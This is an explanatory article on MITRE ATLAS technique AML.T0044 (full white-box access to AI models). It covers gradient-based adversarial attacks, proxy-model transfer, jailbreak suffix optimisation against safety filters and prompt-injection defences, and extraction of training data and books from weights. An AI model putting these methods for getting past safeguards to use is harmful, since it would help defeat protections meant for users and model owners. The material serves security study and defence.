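# Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044): the white-box attacker in MITRE ATLAS

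## What AML.T0044 says and where it sits in ATLAS

Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) is an entry in ATLAS, a public catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems. ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, maintains the catalogue. The entry covers an attacker who knows a model's design, the numbers it learned in training and the set of answers it can give. Security researchers call this white-box access, or full access. With black-box access, or query access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs.

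### A model small enough to write down

A spam filter with two inputs is enough to show the difference. Suppose the filter counts the links in a message (x₁) and the earlier messages between sender and recipient (x₂), and then computes

z = 0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1  and  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here p is the estimated probability that the message is spam. The filter outputs "spam" when p is above 0.5, which happens exactly when z is above zero. The form of the calculation is the model's architecture. The numbers 0.8, −0.5 and −1 are its weights, also called parameters, and their values depend on the emails used in training.

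A message with four links from someone who has written once before gives a z of 1.7 and a p of about 0.85, so the filter blocks it. A spammer with query access sees the verdict, perhaps with the probability, and has to keep sending variants. A spammer who has the weights can calculate that z drops below zero only if 0.8x₁ is less than 1.5, so the message can have at most one link. This calculation doesn't require sending any messages that the filter's owner could notice.

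Nobody can solve a large neural network by hand like this, so attackers use its gradient, which lists how fast a chosen quantity changes as each input or weight changes. For the message above, p rises by about 0.10 per extra link and falls by about 0.07 per earlier message, so changing the number of links has more effect. Computers can calculate the gradient for models with billions of weights, provided they have the weights.

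Gray-box access lies in between. For instance, a spammer might know the formula but not its three weights. Because this model is so small, three well-chosen queries are enough to work out all three weights if the filter reports p exactly. Recovering the weights of a large model is harder.

### How MITRE built ATLAS

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE, Microsoft and several other organisations published in October 2020. They took the layout from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional computer intrusions, which security teams already knew how to read. The matrix became ATLAS in 2021. The data file behind the website, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), gives 23 October 2020 as the collection's creation date.

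MITRE organizes ATLAS by tactic and technique. A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as gaining initial access to a system, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. ATLAS also has case studies, which break real incidents and research exercises into steps and tag each step with a technique.

The July 2026 release of ATLAS has 16 tactics, running from Reconnaissance to Impact. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The two without one are AI Model Access, which contains T0044, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on the model.

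ATLAS has grown quickly. The September 2025 release held 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). It included new material on AI agents, which MITRE developed with the company Zenity. MITRE added a sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, that October. MITRE (2026) has since made it easier for outsiders to propose techniques and case studies, and has moved ATLAS to monthly releases. Details such as a technique's maturity level can now change from one month to the next.

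### The record, field by field

MITRE's definition of T0044 says that adversaries may gain full "white-box" access to a model, meaning "complete knowledge of the model architecture, its parameters, and class ontology". They may then exfiltrate the model (copy it out of the victim's systems) to build and check attacks offline, where their behaviour is hard to detect.

"Class ontology" means the set of labels a model can output. The spam filter has two, while a system that recognises objects in photographs may have thousands. An attacker can learn the labels without full access by querying the model repeatedly or by finding a configuration file or documentation. MITRE lists this as a separate technique, Discover AI Model Ontology (T0013).

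The phrase fits a language model poorly, because the model produces text piece by piece and the closest thing it has to a list of classes is its vocabulary of word fragments. MITRE applies T0013 only to predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast, but the platforms field of T0044 lists predictive, generative and agentic AI. The wording probably dates from when classifiers were the usual target.

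The definition links to Craft Adversarial Data (T0043), which MITRE also restricts to predictive AI. The nearest match for language models is LLM Jailbreak (T0054), which covers getting a model to produce what its developer meant it to withhold. MITRE mentions white-box methods and changing the weights in that entry, but T0044 doesn't link to it. T0044 is therefore a weaker guide to attacks on chatbots than its list of platforms suggests.

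AML.T0044 was created on 13 May 2021 and last modified on 27 May 2026. A large first batch of techniques shares the creation date, so it mostly reflects when the catalogue was first filled, and the idea itself is older. Most techniques also share the modification date.

That bulk edit replaced any earlier modification date on the record, which makes it harder to tell when Full ML Model Access was renamed Full AI Model Access. The switch from "ML" to "AI" very likely came in April 2025. Eleven of the 16 tactics list 9 April 2025 as their last modification date, including AI Attack Staging, formerly ML Attack Staging, and MITRE's update log lists a release that month. The description of the Persistence tactic still refers to "modified ML artifacts".

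The T0044 record lists no sub-techniques, no counterpart in ATT&CK and no references to supporting papers or incidents. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defensive measures, reproduces the definition in MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* but does not yet link the technique to any artifacts, the files and other digital objects D3FEND uses to match attacks with defences.

The maturity field reads "Demonstrated". MITRE added this field in September 2025 to show how much evidence stands behind a technique's use, on a scale with three levels:

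- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: someone has shown it to work in a red-team exercise (an attack by testers on the defender's side) or on a realistic system.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

The scale does not measure severity, so "Demonstrated" does not mean "medium risk". It also does not measure how common full access is. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) has full access to it within minutes, without attacking anyone.

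### Four kinds of access

MITRE places AI Model Access fourth among the tactics, after Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Initial Access. It contains four techniques, which differ in what the attacker can see and interact with.

| Technique | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can do | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AI Model Access (T0044) | Architecture, weights and output labels | Run the model privately, compute gradients, test attacks offline | Demonstrated |
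| AI Model Inference API Access (T0040) | Outputs for inputs of the attacker's choice | Probe the model, refine an attack by trial, send the finished input to the live system | Realized |
| AI-Enabled Product or Service (T0047) | The product's behaviour, sometimes with model details in logs or metadata | Reach the model indirectly, through the product | Realized |
| Physical Environment Access (T0041) | Possibly nothing of the model | Change what a camera or other sensor picks up before the data reach the model | Demonstrated |

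An inference API lets software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. If the spam filter had one, a spammer could submit messages and read p. If the filter ran inside a webmail service, the spammer would have the product-level access of T0047 and might learn only whether a test message landed in the inbox. An example of physical access is putting a sticker on a road sign that a car's camera will read.

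MITRE points out that access to a model's API can help an attacker target more than one system. Foundation models, which are large and general-purpose, cost so much to train that many products share the same one. An attacker can look for a weakness through the model's API and then exploit it in someone else's application built on the same model.

Full access gives the most knowledge of the four kinds of access, but it does not include the others. A spammer who has a filter's weights still has to get an email to the running filter. In practice, an attacker who wants to affect a running system will combine full access with one of the other three. MITRE describes such combinations under Verify Attack (T0042), where an attacker can check an attack digitally and carry it out later in the physical world, or check it once and use it against many devices that run copies of the same model.

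### A state that other techniques lead to

T0044 describes a condition the attacker is in, whereas most ATLAS entries describe an action, such as scanning a network, poisoning a dataset or sending a phishing message. The definition uses the verb "gain" but doesn't specify how the attacker gains access, which makes the technique hard for defenders to monitor. A security team can watch for someone copying files out of a storage bucket, but there is no comparable event to watch for in possession itself, and an attacker can get an open-weight model without breaking in.

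Other ATLAS entries describe how an attacker gets full access. The simplest route is the sub-technique Models (T0002.001), in which attackers search public sources for model files in common formats such as ONNX or PyTorch. If they find the model the victim uses, they have full access to the target. A model that only resembles it gives them full access to a proxy, and attacks that work on the proxy may not work on the target.

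The other route is theft. AI Artifact Collection (T0035) covers gathering models, datasets and related records inside the victim's systems, and Exfiltration via Cyber Means (T0025) covers getting them out by conventional hacking. MITRE rates both as Realized, one level above T0044. The ratings can differ because a thief can carry out both techniques by taking only a training dataset or usage records, without getting a model.

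These routes do not follow the order of the matrix. An attacker who steals the model goes through Collection (the twelfth column) and Exfiltration (the fifteenth) before reaching AI Model Access (the fourth). The definition of T0044 also allows for an attacker who reads the model inside the victim's network first and copies it out afterwards, though the attacker can work unobserved only after obtaining the copy.

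Four techniques show what the attacker can do next:

- Craft Adversarial Data (T0043) means altering an input so that the model gives the output the attacker wants. One of its sub-techniques, White-Box Optimization, requires full access, and MITRE considers its results the most effective against the target model.
- Verify Attack (T0042) means checking that the attack works. On a private copy this takes no queries to the victim at all.
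- Manipulate AI Model (T0018) means changing the weights, the architecture or the files packaged with them, for example to add behaviour that only certain inputs set off.
- AI Intellectual Property Theft (T0048.004) covers the commercial loss. Whoever steals a model that its owner rents out by the query can use it without limit and without paying.

An attacker with full access under T0044 knows the model's weights and can change their own copy however they like, but this does not let them change the copy the victim runs. To change the victim's copy, they need write access to the victim's files or have to get the victim to install an altered version.

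The definition of T0044 links only to crafting adversarial data and verifying the attack. The rest of the chain, from public downloads and theft to manipulation and lost revenue, is an interpretation of separate ATLAS entries.

### How NIST draws the line

ATLAS and other reference works on these attacks do not all use "white-box" in the same sense. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the 2025 edition of the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data. An attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data counts as gray-box.

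By that standard, many attackers with Full AI Model Access are gray-box attackers. MITRE's definition does not mention training data, and a person who downloads an open-weight model often gets the weights without that data. The difference matters little for the spam filter, because an attacker needs only its three weights to get a message through. It matters more when the attacker wants to learn about the training data, because a NIST white-box attacker already has it. A claim that a defence withstands "white-box attacks" may rest on either definition, so readers need to check which.

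In the NIST scheme, Vassilev and colleagues also separate what attackers know from what they can do, while ATLAS puts the two side by side. They list six capabilities, including query access, control over the inputs a deployed model receives, and control over the model's parameters. In this scheme, T0044 counts as knowledge, inference API access is a capability, and physical access is close to control over inputs. The separation makes it clearer than in ATLAS that reading a model and rewriting it are different powers.

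The two works also use the category for different purposes. Vassilev and colleagues say that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and that the main reason to study these attacks is to test systems against the worst case. They describe black-box attacks as the most practical. MITRE presents full access as a position real adversaries may reach, which is a more natural view for models with public weights.

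NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, which act through tools as well as producing text, and adds a separate index of attacks on them. It still uses attacker knowledge to classify attacks, alongside goals, objectives and capabilities.

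## How full access helps an attacker build and test attacks

A spammer who knows a filter's three weights can work out by hand which change will get a message through. For a large model, an attacker sets up the same task as an optimisation problem and has a computer solve it. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to increase the loss:

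maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here x is the original input, y is the right answer and δ is the change. The limit ε caps how much any single number in the input may change, so that a person doesn't notice the alteration in a photograph, for example. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead. Some inputs need other limits. Altered malware still has to run, and Vassilev and colleagues note that methods designed for images can produce network traffic that could not occur in practice.

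### Following the gradient

In 2004 researchers found adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model gives the output the attacker wants) for spam filters that compute a weighted sum. In 2013, according to Vassilev and colleagues, two groups independently used gradients to find them for neural networks as well. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy then published a much faster version, the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one step:

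x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every number in the input moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

In a neural network the gradient changes as the input changes, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues popularised in 2018, takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

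xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size. The projection Π moves any number that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

As an example of the one-step method, suppose a model has weights (2, −3, 1) and bias −0.2, and accepts an input when its score is positive. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) scores 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the model accepts it. The gradient of the score is the list of weights. With ε at 0.1, the attacker moves each value by 0.1 against the sign of its weight and gets (0.4, 0.3, 0.0). The new score is 0.8 − 0.9 + 0 − 0.2 = −0.3, so the model rejects it.

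The score fell by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6, the largest drop possible within the limit. Moving each input up or down by 0.1 at random would flip the decision in only two of the eight possible cases. The gradient's advantage over random changes grows with the number of inputs, because random changes mostly cancel out. A 224×224 image has 150,528 colour values. In a sum that weights them all equally, a change that follows the gradient moves the score nearly 390 times as far as a typical random change of the same size, which is why changes too small to see can alter a model's answer.

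### The same attack through queries

An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient if the system reports its score. The simplest method, called finite differences, is to query the original input, then change each number slightly, one at a time, and query again after each change. This takes 4 queries for the three-input model and 150,529 for the 224×224 colour image. Those queries give only one gradient, so ten steps of projected gradient descent on the image would take about 1.5 million. An attacker with the weights can compute each gradient by running the network once forwards and once backwards.

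Better estimators need far fewer queries. Some change many inputs at once, in random directions, and infer a rough gradient from how the score changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries, and some work even when the system returns only its final label. Researchers have since studied what else an attacker or auditor can get from a small number of queries. Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, used output probabilities to map whole regions of inputs that fool an image classifier, whereas earlier methods look for one example at a time. Their method, which they call ATLAS, is unrelated to MITRE's catalogue. Its success rates matched or beat those of three established query methods.

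For image classifiers, the number of queries is less of an obstacle than the finite-difference figure suggests. Query attacks are still easier to notice because, as MITRE points out, the victim may be monitoring the API.

### Working where nobody is watching

Even 1,000 queries to an API can expose an attacker, because the API's owner can keep logs and look for long runs of nearly identical inputs. The owner can also limit how many queries an account may send. An attacker with a private copy of the model pays only for computing time and alerts nobody when an attempt fails. They can also discard attacks that work only some of the time, test the rest under different conditions, and choose when to use them.

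MITRE ATLAS lists access controls on production models and telemetry logging as mitigations for API access (T0040), but lists neither for full access (T0044).

The ATLAS case that follows the whole sequence most closely is AML.CS0010, in which Microsoft's AI Red Team set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. MITRE dates the exercise to 2020 and breaks it into eight steps:

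1. The team gathered information about the target model.
2. It entered the network with a valid account.
3. It found the model file and the training data.
4. It copied both out by conventional means.
5. It used them to craft evasive inputs offline.
6. It reached the production model through an exposed API.
7. It submitted the inputs there to check that they worked.
8. It replayed them and evaded the live service.

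Five of the eight steps came before the team sent anything to the production model. A defender watching only the API would have had very little time to react, but could have had earlier chances by watching logins and file transfers. The check in step 7 still made sense because a running service may use a newer version of the model or process inputs before the model receives them. The team also took the training data, so it came close to meeting NIST's stricter definition of a white-box attacker.

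MITRE does not tag this case with T0044, although the team clearly had full access, so anyone who searches ATLAS by that tag alone will miss it. The case has no published report, and MITRE does not give a success rate or the number of inputs. The case is good evidence that the sequence can work against a production system, but it provides little evidence of how reliably the sequence works.

There is also less evidence of criminals using gradients than of researchers doing so. MITRE rates White-Box Optimization as Demonstrated, while it rates Manual Modification (altering an input by hand) as Realized. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

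### Proxy models and transfer

An attacker who cannot get the target's weights can build an attack on a proxy, a model they fully control, and hope the attack transfers to the target. Attacks can transfer because models trained for the same task often draw similar boundaries between classes. The boundaries may be similar because models rely on patterns that help predict the right label but that people don't perceive, and two models with similar training data may well learn the same patterns.

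The three-input model also shows why a proxy need not be exact. The attack uses only the signs of the weights. If a proxy has the wrong sign for the third weight, the smallest, the attacker moves the third input the wrong way, but the target's score still falls to −0.1 and the decision flips. If the proxy has the wrong sign for the second weight, the largest, the changes cancel out, the score stays at 0.3 and the attack fails.

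Attackers can train a proxy model on public data that resembles the target's training data, or start from a ready-made model. They can also extract one by sending the target many inputs and training their own model to reproduce its outputs. Researchers at Silent Break Security did this to Proofpoint's email filter in 2019 (AML.CS0008). The filter left its scores in email headers, so the researchers sent many messages through it and trained a small neural network on the scores. By studying the copy, they learned how to write malicious emails that the real filter scored as safe.

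A group at the University of California, Berkeley, took the same approach to machine translation in 2020 (AML.CS0005). They used published papers to find out what data and architectures the commercial services used, then trained an imitation on the services' translations. Adversarial examples built on the imitation made Google Translate and Systran change chosen words, drop sentences or produce vulgar text. Extraction still requires queries, but the attacker makes them at an earlier stage, where they can look like ordinary translation requests.

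MITRE's own red team needed a proxy model to attack a commercial face identification service (AML.CS0012), so it trained one on open data. The team optimised a visual pattern against the proxy and printed it as a patch, which made the real service misidentify a face. To help the patch work in the physical world, the team optimised the pattern over many simulated variations, a method that can cover changes in angle and viewpoint. MITRE tags the optimisation step as White-Box Optimization even though the team had full access only to the proxy, so the tag doesn't prove that an attacker had the target's weights.

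Transfer fails when the proxy and the target differ in ways that matter to the attack. An attack can also overfit to one proxy, which is one reason to build it against several models at once. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Ambra Demontis and colleagues that identifies the target's inherent vulnerability and the proxy's complexity as two main influences on success. The ATLAS cases can't show how often transfer fails, since people rarely write up failed attacks.

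### Services built on open-weight models

When a company runs an open-weight model unchanged, attackers mostly don't need to worry about whether their attacks will transfer, because they can download the same model. They may not know the operator's hidden instructions, extra filters or settings, but they have the weights that determine how the model responds to them.

Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning often changes the public weights only slightly, so an attack built on the public model is more likely to work against the company's version than one built on an unrelated model. The amount of fine-tuning needed to stop an attack from working varies with the model and the task.

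Microsoft's Azure Red Team tested a product with this weakness in February 2020 (AML.CS0011). The product ran AI models on local devices, and the team obtained the public base model behind its target. The team queried this model, studied its responses, and built a system that kept altering an image, in ways people could not see, until the target misclassified it. MITRE tags this as Black-Box Optimization, which suggests the team searched by trial and error even though a public model was available. A private copy is useful for testing even if the attacker does not calculate gradients.

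### Why text is harder

MITRE leaves language models out of T0043 and its sub-techniques, but the same mathematics applies to them. Using it is more complicated because a word can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel's brightness can. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and convert each token into a list of numbers. A gradient can show how those numbers should change, but the new numbers usually don't match any token. The attacker has to substitute the closest real token, which may undo the improvement.

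Andy Zou and colleagues found a way around much of this problem in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a short suffix that makes a model likely to begin its answer with a text of the attacker's choice. If t₁ to t_T are the tokens of that text, the attacker minimises

L(suffix) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | prompt, suffix, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

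The method uses the gradient only to shortlist promising token swaps. It then runs the model on the shortlist and keeps the swap that reduces the loss most. Optimising a 20-token suffix takes 500 steps with 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). An API owner would probably notice that many near-identical queries, but nobody else sees the queries an attacker runs on a private copy.

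Someone who only wants harmful text from an open-weight model can fine-tune their own copy to stop refusing. Attacks through the input, including jailbreaks and prompt injections, matter when the model runs on somebody else's system. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against such attacks and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. They called current gradient attacks on text unreliable and used one against only one defence, a protective prompt called RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning, in which a second language model learns from feedback to write better attacks, reached 98% without using gradients from the target. Against other defences, they used an evolutionary search,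 in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts.

Human attackers did better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a subset of the challenges, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Knowing how a defence worked also helped the search, which beat a defence called MELON 95% of the time with that knowledge and 76% without it. In 2025, gradients gave attackers of text models no clear advantage over methods that need only the model's outputs. The evidence is thin, however, because the researchers picked whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence and compared gradients directly with another method only once.

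Gradient methods have improved since. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI coding agents more than 30 published attack algorithms and a fixed computing budget, and had them write better algorithms for finding attack text. One test used 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which the attacks had to get past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that developers use to filter unsafe messages. Two separate runs produced algorithms that succeeded 75% and 80% of the time, against 47.5% for the best published one. Each attack took up to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which a current data-centre GPU can perform in well under an hour. A real attack would also have to get the model behind the filter to comply.

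The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist prompt injection. The agents had developed their algorithms on three smaller, unrelated models, using random strings of tokens as target outputs. The best algorithm still made Meta-SecAlign output a chosen word in all 50 test cases. It needed Meta-SecAlign's weights to compute each attack text, so the algorithm transferred between models, but this doesn't mean a single attack text would work on several models.

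| Target | Attack | Needs the target's weights | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Greedy Coordinate Gradient | Yes | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| RPO | Reinforcement learning | No | 98% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta-SecAlign, agent tasks | Evolutionary search | No | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Best published gradient method | Yes | 47.5% | *Claudini* |
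| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Agent-designed gradient method | Yes | 80% | *Claudini* |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, forced word | Best earlier method, after tuning | Yes | 82% | *Claudini* |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, forced word | Agent-designed gradient method | Yes | 100% | *Claudini* |

The 96% and the 100% for Meta-SecAlign come from different tasks, so they are not comparable. The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas, and they did much worse when they started from Greedy Coordinate Gradient alone. Their routine search still beat every published method in these tests. The search depended on running the target models repeatedly, which is easy for anyone with a private copy.

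Gradient-based attacks are easier on models that also accept images, because pixel values can change gradually. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) applied projected gradient descent to the image input of two open-weight models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, and measured how well they answered questions about the altered images. Both became less accurate. LLaVA was more accurate on unaltered images but lost more accuracy under attack, especially when larger changes were allowed.

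## What can be read out of a model's weights

An attacker with a private copy of a model can use it to prepare attacks on somebody else's system, and can also study what the copy contains. The model is valuable intellectual property. The weights hold traces of the training data, which may include private records, copyrighted books or examples that a company paid experts to write. The files that come with the weights may contain prompts, settings or passwords.

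### Files packaged with the weights

The packaged files take the least skill to exploit because the attacker only has to open them. MITRE notes that GGUF, a file format for language models, can store templates, system instructions and tool-calling settings alongside the weights. A chat template is the set of markers that software puts around each message to separate the user's words from the model's. System instructions specify how the model should behave in a particular product, and a company may regard them as a trade secret.

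ATLAS covers this material in several entries. Extract LLM System Prompt (T0056) covers an attacker who gets the instructions by prompting the model or finding a configuration file. Unsecured Credentials (T0055) covers passwords and keys left in files on a compromised system. Modify Prompt Construction Logic (T0018.003), which MITRE added in July 2026, covers attackers who change the templates.

An attacker who gets only the weights gets none of these files. A password can still end up in the weights if it appeared in the training data, but its owner can change it after a leak. Leaks of other training data are often harder to repair, because people can't change facts such as their medical history.

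### Three attacks on training data

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker tries to learn | What full access can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A complete record | Whether the record was in the training data | Exact loss, internal activations, gradients |
| Model inversion | A label or part of a record | The missing details, or an input typical of the label | Exact gradients to guide the search |
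| Training-data extraction | A short opening passage, or nothing | Memorised data, word for word or nearly so | Exact probabilities, control over how the model chooses words, unlimited trials |

Internal activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes between its input and its output.

Membership inference can do harm even though the attacker already has the record. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, learning that somebody's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) write in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that in most situations membership alone is not a serious privacy risk. Researchers mostly use membership inference to estimate how much a model leaks in general.

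### How token probabilities measure memorisation

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To find the chance that it reproduces a particular passage, multiply the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each calculated with the correct earlier tokens in place:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Suppose an attacker enters the start of a customer record, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.5 to the next four tokens of the real record. The product is 0.342, so the model would complete the record correctly about one time in three.

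The product shrinks quickly as a passage gets longer. For 50 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, it is about one in a quadrillion. It rises to about 0.5% at 0.9 per token and about 60% at 0.99. Ordinary text contains enough unpredictable words to keep the product tiny, so a long passage with a high product is strong evidence of memorisation.

Anyone with the weights can get all 50 probabilities by running the model over the passage once. An attacker who sees only the generated text has to sample repeatedly, and a passage with a probability of 0.1% appears about once in 1,000 attempts. Some APIs report token probabilities, which removes much of this difference, but *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) reports that many commercial ones do not. The method in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates the missing probabilities from repeated samples.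 It works on recent proprietary models but needs many queries.

The calculation only tests a passage the attacker already has or can guess. To recover unknown text, the attacker has to make the model generate it.

### Books inside open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the calculation to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers had used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

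Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3. But 91% of the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lay in passages the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%, and 43% lay in passages with a probability of at least 50%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, less than 0.4% of the text met even the 1% threshold. An author can therefore learn very little from a dataset average about how much of their own book a model has memorised.

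To check for false alarms, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. From the book they show as an example, it reproduced only widely copied quotations, including Bible verses. They also tested Llama on books published after its training. For one of these novels, the probability of Llama reproducing any given passage was below one in a quadrillion, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations.

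They then had Llama 3.1 70B write out the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step, and inserted a chapter heading whenever the model stopped. The output scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case.

This kind of extraction does not always require full access. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered parts of the same book from four closed commercial models through queries alone: 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so the figures are not a ranking, and most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. They chose most of the books using measurements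 of what Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, had memorised.

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. A company can add refusals and filters to its own service, but someone with a private copy can run the model without the filters and train away the refusals. Full access also lets researchers measure passages that a model would almost never produce in ordinary use.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) goes beyond exact copies and shows how to calculate a minimum probability that a model produces a passage with only small differences. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) adds a statistical test for how high a score must be to support a claim of memorisation.

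### Recovering a developer's training examples

Companies often train a model further on selected examples that teach it to follow instructions, reason or refuse harmful requests. These examples can be a large part of a company's competitive advantage. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to recover many of them.

Developers usually introduce the chat template at this later stage of training, so the model associates its markers with these examples. Someone running an open-weight model can enter just the marker that opens a user's message, and the model will write a question and answer it, often in nearly the same words as a training example. Commercial services normally add the template themselves, so the attack does not work on them directly.

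Barbero and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2, because its developer had published the training data, including 939,000 instruction examples. They generated a million samples from the 13-billion-weight version and searched for the training example closest to each. Comparing by meaning found at least ten times as many matches as comparing character by character, which found almost none. In one case, the model reproduced a maths question but changed some of the multiple-choice options. The two versions scored 0.70 for matching characters and 0.99 for meaning.

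Similar meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than identical text, since a model that has learned what exam questions look like may produce a close match by chance. The researchers also chose their cut-off for a match by hand. A second experiment, in which they trained a smaller OLMo model on about 930,000 of the extracted samples, is more informative about the commercial risk. On six of eight benchmarks, this model did about as well as one trained on the original examples. It did worse on instruction following (50% against 66%) and a set of hard maths problems (17% against 21%). A competitor could therefore get much of the benefit of the data without recovering it exactly.

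### Working backwards from a change in the weights

An attacker can invert a face recognition model that has one label per person by starting with random pixels and adjusting them along the gradient to raise one person's score. The resulting image may resemble that person, though it is often closer to an average of the training photographs than to any one of them. An attacker with query access can do the same by estimating the gradient from confidence scores.

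The method does not carry over easily to text, where gradients are harder to use. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, avoided the problem by selecting existing documents instead of generating new ones. Their method needs a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and it looks for documents that would move the weights in the same direction as the fine-tuning data did.

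Suppose fine-tuning changed two weights by (+2, −1). Training on document A would change them by (+1, −0.5), and training on document B by (−1, +1). Multiplying each document's entries by the matching entries of the actual change and adding the products gives 2.5 for A and −3 for B, so A is the better candidate. The full method picks a set of documents whose combined effect on the weights best matches the actual change.

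In one test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news stories into four categories, then selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages and labelled them with the fine-tuned model. A new model trained on these passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 88% when trained on the true training data and about 66% when trained on randomly chosen passages labelled by the fine-tuned model. An attacker with only query access could also label random passages, so the gap between 66% and 80% roughly measures what the weights added.

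The selected passages were useful but did not closely resemble the real data. Selection reduced the measured distance between the two datasets only from 1.11 to 1.07. The method is more of a threat to a company's trade secrets than to the privacy of the people in its data. It assumes that the attacker knows details of the training procedure, such as the number of steps.

### Membership inference: how much do the weights add?

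Most membership attacks rely on the loss, which tends to be lower for data the model has trained on. For text, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities, so an attacker can compute it from an API that returns those probabilities. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, the best possible attack uses nothing from the model except its loss, so access to the weights would not help an attacker who already has the loss.

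Suri and colleagues showed that one of these assumptions fails for stochastic gradient descent, the standard family of training methods. Their attack uses gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate how much a record influenced the weights. They compared it with LiRA, a leading attack that uses only outputs. Each score below is an AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set, so guessing scores 0.5.

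| Data | LiRA, outputs only | Attack using the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 0.644 | 0.703 |
| Handwritten digits, odd or even | 0.568 | 0.542 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.578 | 0.594 |

The weights clearly helped only with the shopping records, where the attack using them found 13.7% of the training records with false alarms limited to 1%, against 4.7% for LiRA. The models were tiny. The attack also requires knowing every other record in the training data and does much worse without that knowledge, so it suits an auditor better than an attacker.

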